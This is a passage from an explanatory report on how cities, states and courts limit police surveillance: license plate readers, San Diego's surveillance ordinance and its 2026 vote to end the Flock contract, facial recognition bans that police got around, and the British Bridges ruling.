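Even if a state deletes its data or never collects any, its police may still be able to use data collected in other states. Vermont's police have largely stopped using plate readers in the state, but VTDigger found that they had obtained more than 100 searches of Flock's network since 2023 through a regional intelligence hub. In one case, a Massachusetts man allegedly began a sexual conversation in late September 2025 with a Hartford investigator who was posing online as a 13-year-old girl. On October 8 the hub put a car linked to the man on a Flock hotlist, and the investigator tracked it for a month until he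 came to Vermont and police arrested him. He later pleaded guilty to a federal charge. The car belonged to a relative who, as far as VTDigger knows, was never a suspect. Police say the searches comply with Vermont law, which does not address out-of-state cameras.

Even in Vermont, it was hard to tell what data police stored. State officials told the town of Manchester that using its five Flock cameras was legal partly because the information was not stored. VTDigger found that outside agencies had run millions of searches that included those cameras. Searching past movements requires stored records, so the officials probably misunderstood how the system worked.

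Finally, legislators can change the retention period. New Hampshire's plate reader statute, which both permits police to use readers and limits that use, was due to expire on January 1, 2027. A short act approved on May 28, 2026 canceled the expiry, as the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1059 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026) shows. The House transportation committee had backed it 15 to 0, according to the docket for the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026). If legislators had instead changed the three-minute limit to three years, police could not have recovered plate records they had already deleted, but they would have begun building an archive the same day.

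## Council approval, bans and court orders

Most cities have nothing as strict as New Hampshire's three-minute rule. Their main protection is usually a person or body that can refuse a new use, such as a council that votes on police equipment or a judge who can order a system shut off.

### How a surveillance ordinance runs

San Diego wrote its surveillance ordinance in response to the streetlight affair. The council gave final approval in August 2022, according to Wray's *San Diego's surveillance tech ordinance receives approval* (2022). The city calls it the TRUST Ordinance, for "Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology". It also created a Privacy Advisory Board to review tools before the council votes. The board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) describes the steps.

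Suppose the police want to add plate readers to existing traffic cameras. They write an impact report covering the equipment, its risks, its record in other cities and the alternatives they considered. They also write a use policy listing the purposes, the permitted uses, who can see the data and how long the city keeps it. They hold at least one public meeting in every council district where the readers would go, then send both documents to the board before asking companies for bids.

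The board can support the plan, support it with changes, object, or make no recommendation. Its advice does not bind the council. The council can approve the readers only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the plan protects civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.

Approval covers only the purposes and places named in the use policy. A department needs another vote to use the tool for anything else or anywhere else. It also needs a vote before accepting surveillance equipment as a gift, so it can't avoid review by taking free tools, a risk the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned about. The limit on purposes is the most direct rule against function creep in any of the cities discussed here, but it is only as strict as the list. With "public safety" on the list, as in 2016, detectives would not have needed a new vote.

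By February 1 each year, the department reports how it used the tool, who received the data, and which software updates changed what the tool can do. A purpose limit would not cover those changes. After the report, the council decides whether the use should continue.

If the board does nothing for 90 days, city staff can go to the council without the board's advice, so delay by the board helps the department. But if the council has not approved an existing tool within four meetings of first considering it, the ordinance requires the department to stop using the tool, much as a sunset term would.

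### The 2023 vote

San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board first met in March 2023. A month later, the police told it they wanted cameras and license plate readers on 500 streetlights, and in June the board advised the city council to refuse. According to a draft of its memo, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the police had not named the company that would supply the plate readers. Their list of uses was also open-ended. It included investigating offenses that "erode the public safety of community members", a phrase the police declined to explain. The board warned that such a list could lead to "scope creep".

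The vendor's name was missing partly because of the ordinance. Wray (2023), in *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*, explains that the board wanted to know about vendors before it decided, but staff needed the council's approval before they could engage one.

On August 1, 2023 the council approved the cameras 7–2 and the plate readers 6–3. The city could keep video for 15 days and plate data for 30, Axios reported. The majority argued that the police had followed the new rules and that the rules were working as intended.

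The ordinance did not prevent the new use. The police wanted it, the board objected, and the council approved it in public. In 2016, by contrast, council members had approved police cameras without realizing it. In 2023 nine members voted on the record after hearing the objections, and one of them, Vivian Moreno, opposed the plate readers because immigration authorities might get the data. Residents who disagreed with the decision knew who was responsible and when the question would come up again.

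Open approval also has drawbacks for opponents. Supporters can cite the procedure as proof that the use is legitimate, and a vote for a loosely worded policy also approves uses nobody mentioned at the hearing.

### Tools the city already had

The ordinance also applied to equipment already in use, and city staff found more than 300 such technologies. Chloe Madison, an adviser to the mayor, told the council that covering 300 tools in nine districts would take about 2,700 community meetings a year, or more than seven a day. By July 2023 no tool had completed the process. The council unanimously extended the one-year grace period by three years, to September 2026.

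The council also voted 6–2 in January 2024 to narrow the ordinance. According to Axios (2024), the majority said the rules covered uncontroversial items such as key cards for city employees. Civil liberties groups accepted some of the exemptions but not all.

Both changes were reasonable responses to an unmanageable workload, but they left unreviewed tools in daily use for up to four years after the council passed a law requiring their review. According to minutes of the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026), a city official said in April 2026 that staff would bring more than 24 further technologies to the board and expected to finish by September. A city that reviewed searchable databases and cameras before key cards might have finished the important reviews within the first year.

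### The annual review, 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board advised the council to stop using plate readers until the police made several changes. Its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) says that neither the police nor Flock, which supplied the readers, was complying with the ordinance. The board wanted Flock to state in writing that no outsider had received the city's data except as already reported. It thought the audit logs probably showed only activity inside the police department's own part of Flock's system, so the city had no practical way to check for itself. Two months later Mountain View disclosed the kind of access that worried the board.

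The city defended the readers in Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review*, saying that they made up for a shortage of officers and that car thefts had fallen by 20%. Car thefts were also falling in much of the country, so the readers may explain only part of the drop. The police also reported that the readers had helped in 11 homicide cases, and the board asked how many homicides there had been.

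On December 9, San Diego's council approved the use policies for all 54 police technologies after nearly six hours of comment and debate (KPBS, *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology*, 2025). The vote on plate readers was 5–3 (Times of San Diego, 2025). It was the second time the council had overruled its board, and in mid-2026 a majority voted again to keep the Flock contract.

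The board also did not know about the police department's contract for Flock Nova until Axios reported it, and its chair, Tim Blood, then asked for a formal role in deciding what needs review, according to Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026). The police had treated the pilot as exempt. As long as departments decide whether the ordinance applies to their own technology, the council can reject only what they submit.

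The plate readers lost support in the fall of 2026. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the city over them in September. In October, Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the readers several times, withdrew his support because immigrant families feared them, and a council committee voted to end the contract. On November 12, news broke that the police had used the readers to follow one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship.

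NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports that the police internal affairs unit had used plate readers in six misconduct investigations, and that a police spokeswoman said such investigations were among the authorized uses. Investigating an officer who may have taken advantage of a victim is a respectable aim, but the police did it by tracking the victim, a use that council members had not pictured when they voted for a tool against serious crime. The board had objected to open-ended uses three years earlier.

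Two more members changed sides, giving opponents enough votes to override a veto. The council president moved the annual review up from December, and on November 16 the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the use of plate readers. It voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras but kept dozens of other police technologies. Mayor Todd Gloria had said in October that limiting the readers meant "making life easier for criminals", but he promised not to veto the decision, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). PANA, the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans, had campaigned against the cameras and republished local coverage of the vote.

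By noon the day after the refusal, every officer except two administrators had lost access. The city kept plate data already saved as evidence and began working with Flock to erase the rest, according to PANA's San Diego Union-Tribune article *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). The city will remove the cameras by February 1, 2027, according to Ludy's *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* (2026).

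The ordinance's role in this is debatable. It gave the council a yearly vote, and the board's reports gave opponents specific failures to cite. But the council could have canceled the contract without an ordinance, as many others did, and the members who switched cited public fear and the tracking of the victim, not the board's findings. The vote also ended the practice only after three years of use. San Diego has now turned off police streetlight cameras twice in a little over six years. A future council could approve a third network, but it would have to do so openly.

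### How often councils refuse

Nobody appears to have published a multi-city count of how often councils or advisory boards reject surveillance requests. San Diego has figures, mostly for its police department. In December 2025 its council approved all 54 policies it voted on, 52 of them unanimously. In April 2026 the city's Privacy Advisory Board unanimously accepted the police report on 53 technologies after setting the plate readers aside for separate review, according to its *Minutes of Special Meeting* (2026).

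The council overrode detailed objections to the plate readers, but its 100% approval rate is weaker evidence of lax review for the other tools. Many of them, such as robots for SWAT teams, may deserve approval, and a department that expects to lose a vote may never ask for one. Stanley mentions that Chicago and Detroit bought equipment similar to live facial recognition but never turned it on, after realizing how much opposition it would cause. Approval rates don't include those decisions. A better measure would count the requests that departments withdrew or changed during review, as well as those the council rejected.

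### Bans and searches by someone else

A ban does not depend on a yearly vote, but it usually binds only the city that passes it. In 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. The next year its police put a surveillance camera photo of a suspect in a bulletin asking neighboring agencies for help. A regional intelligence center that received the bulletin ran a facial recognition search, according to Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches*, but the police could say they had asked only for help finding a man.

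San Francisco officers later asked the intelligence center or the police in nearby Daly City for at least five face searches, none of which succeeded, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized by Biometric Update. The department eventually admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed most of the violations on two officers. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that a nonprofit group sued in July 2024. The police said they had faced no consequences from the city, according to FindBiometrics. Police in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, made 13 such requests from 2020 on, and several led to arrests.

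In September 2020, Pittsburgh's council passed a facial recognition ban that exempted software produced or shared by other police departments. Councilmember Ricky Burgess pointed out the exemption when the ban passed. "This does not stop facial recognition," he said, according to The Markup (2021).

These bans still seem to have reduced the searches. San Francisco police are known to have evaded the city's ban six times in about five years, and a department of that size would probably have run far more searches without one. The real number may be higher, because investigators could find only recorded requests. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said the police were using the technology "but not saying they are using it".

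New Orleans officers had a more powerful alternative in Project NOLA, the private network that sent them live alerts. It has about 5,000 cameras, more than 200 of them with facial recognition. The police used its alerts for about two years before the public learned of them. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably violated the city's 2022 ordinance.

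In July she asked the council to make them legal. Biometric Update reports that she cited the attack on Bourbon Street that January and a jail escape in May, when Project NOLA's facial recognition had tracked one of the escapees. These are the best cases for live recognition, since the police were looking for particular dangerous people and had little time. The proposed ordinance would have authorized the system (Agaro, 2025), but the council postponed it several times. In August Councilmember Oliver Thomas, then running for mayor, withdrew it, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

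The council had formally blocked a use that the police wanted and the system could deliver. But officers were still sending photos to Project NOLA in November 2025, according to emails that privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests. Project NOLA's founder, Bryan Lagarde, told one detective that he had reactivated her account. Biometric Update reports that police regained access to the network in December, while live alerts officially stayed suspended.

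Some of those photo searches might have been lawful, because the ordinance allows face searches in violent crime cases under certain conditions. The police department did not make that argument. It dismissed Wollenweber's complaint on the grounds that sending a photo to Project NOLA did not count as "use" of facial recognition. Under that interpretation, the ordinance would not limit searches that outsiders run for officers.

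The council also had less to vote down than San Diego's did, because Project NOLA has no police contract to cancel. Officers dealt with it by email and on their personal phones. Lagarde controls who goes on the watchlist, according to Wollenweber. The city has some leverage, because Project NOLA mounted cameras on city property with police permission, which the city could presumably withdraw.

### Plate reader contracts that ended

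Cities have most often refused these systems by ending contracts. *Cities Are Shredding Their AI Surveillance Contracts en Masse* (Wilkins) cites an NPR count of at least 30 cities that canceled contracts with Flock between the start of 2025 and February 2026. By late August 2026, Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. Ninety of them did so in August, about four times as many as in July, TechSpot reports. Secure Justice campaigns against such systems and has a reason to count generously, but cancellations are clearly rising. Flock has about 7,000 police agencies as customers, so it had lost roughly 3% of its network if each cancellation removed one agency.

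Cities' reasons for cutting ties with the license-plate reader company Flock varied but often involved data sharing. Fortune (2026) reports that officials in Cave Creek, a small town in Arizona, concluded they could not guarantee residents' privacy once outside agencies had searched the data. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Boston, Flagstaff and Santa Clara suspended or ended their contracts early in the year.

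A canceled contract does not remove the camera from the pole, and a city may need weeks or months to take it down. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists how individual contracts ended, and Michigan Public's *Communities across Michigan move to ditch Flock cameras* (2026) covers Westland, near Detroit:

| Place | Who ended it | What happened to the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego, California | city council, November 2026 | disconnected within days; removal due by February 1, 2027 |
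| Cave Creek, Arizona | town officials, August 2026 | town crews took them down |
| Westland, Michigan | police chief, who let the contract expire | gradual removal over several months |
| Union Township, Ohio | trustees, October 2026 | covered with bags until removal |
| City of Newburgh, New York | city vote, October 2026 | the neighboring town of Newburgh still uses its own |

These decisions apply only within city limits. A Newburgh resident who drives across the city line, for example, passes cameras that the city cannot turn off. In Westland nobody voted, because the chief decided not to ask the council for a renewal after residents objected. The chief's decision was also a refusal, but the next chief could reverse it just as quietly.

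A city may also switch vendors and keep using plate readers. Breached.company, a security blog, cites a news report that some cities have dropped Flock and hired its rival Axon. The evidence is thin, but the motive is clear, since a council can object to one vendor's conduct without objecting to plate readers. States can act more broadly. Texas and Florida both significantly restricted the use of Flock within two weeks of each other, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*.

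A council that removes a whole system because it cannot control one use also loses the uses people wanted, such as gathering evidence of crimes. Austin dropped Flock in June 2025. The following May its mayor, Kirk Watson, said the cameras could have helped police find three suspects in a shooting spree sooner, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). San Diego's old streetlights recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a man who was running away, and the video helped to convict the deputy.

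### Courts

A court can stop a system without a council majority, but only if the government obeys the order. Buenos Aires switched off its facial recognition when a judge ordered it to, whereas Russia ignored the *Glukhin* judgment. In Britain the leading case is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided on August 11, 2020.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, complained that police had used live facial recognition near him twice, on a busy shopping street before Christmas 2017 and outside an arms fair where he was protesting in March 2018. The software compared passing faces with watchlists of 400 to 800 people and immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match. The High Court ruled for the police in 2019, and Bridges appealed.

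The Court of Appeal found that the police had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Their documents allowed them to list wanted people and suspects, but also "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anybody. The documents also set no real limits on where the cameras could go. The interference with privacy therefore lacked a sufficient legal basis. The ruling addressed the easiest step in repurposing a camera, which is adding a new list of names.

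The judges also found that the force's assessment of the data protection risks was inadequate because it wrongly assumed that the use was lawful, and that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court understood why the manufacturer kept its training data secret, but held that the secrecy did not excuse a public body from its own duty to check for bias.

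Bridges lost on proportionality. The court agreed with the High Court that the benefits outweighed the slight effect on him, and it refused to add in the slight effects on everyone else who walked past. This refusal matters a great deal for a city-wide network, whose harm comes mostly from its scale. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully but did not forbid them to use the technology again.

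After *Bridges*, the police rewrote their rules and resumed using live facial recognition. In 2022 the College of Policing published national guidance that allowed watchlists to include some victims, witnesses and associates of wanted people, as well as suspects and missing people. The guidance did more to meet the demand for written criteria than to limit how the technology is used. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists in London are now more than twenty times as long as those in *Bridges*.

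Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in 2024 after a false facial recognition alert. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court, arguing that it still left officers too free to choose where to put the cameras. Parliament had not passed a specific law on police facial recognition by December 2025, when the Home Office opened a consultation on one, more than five years after the Court of Appeal's ruling.
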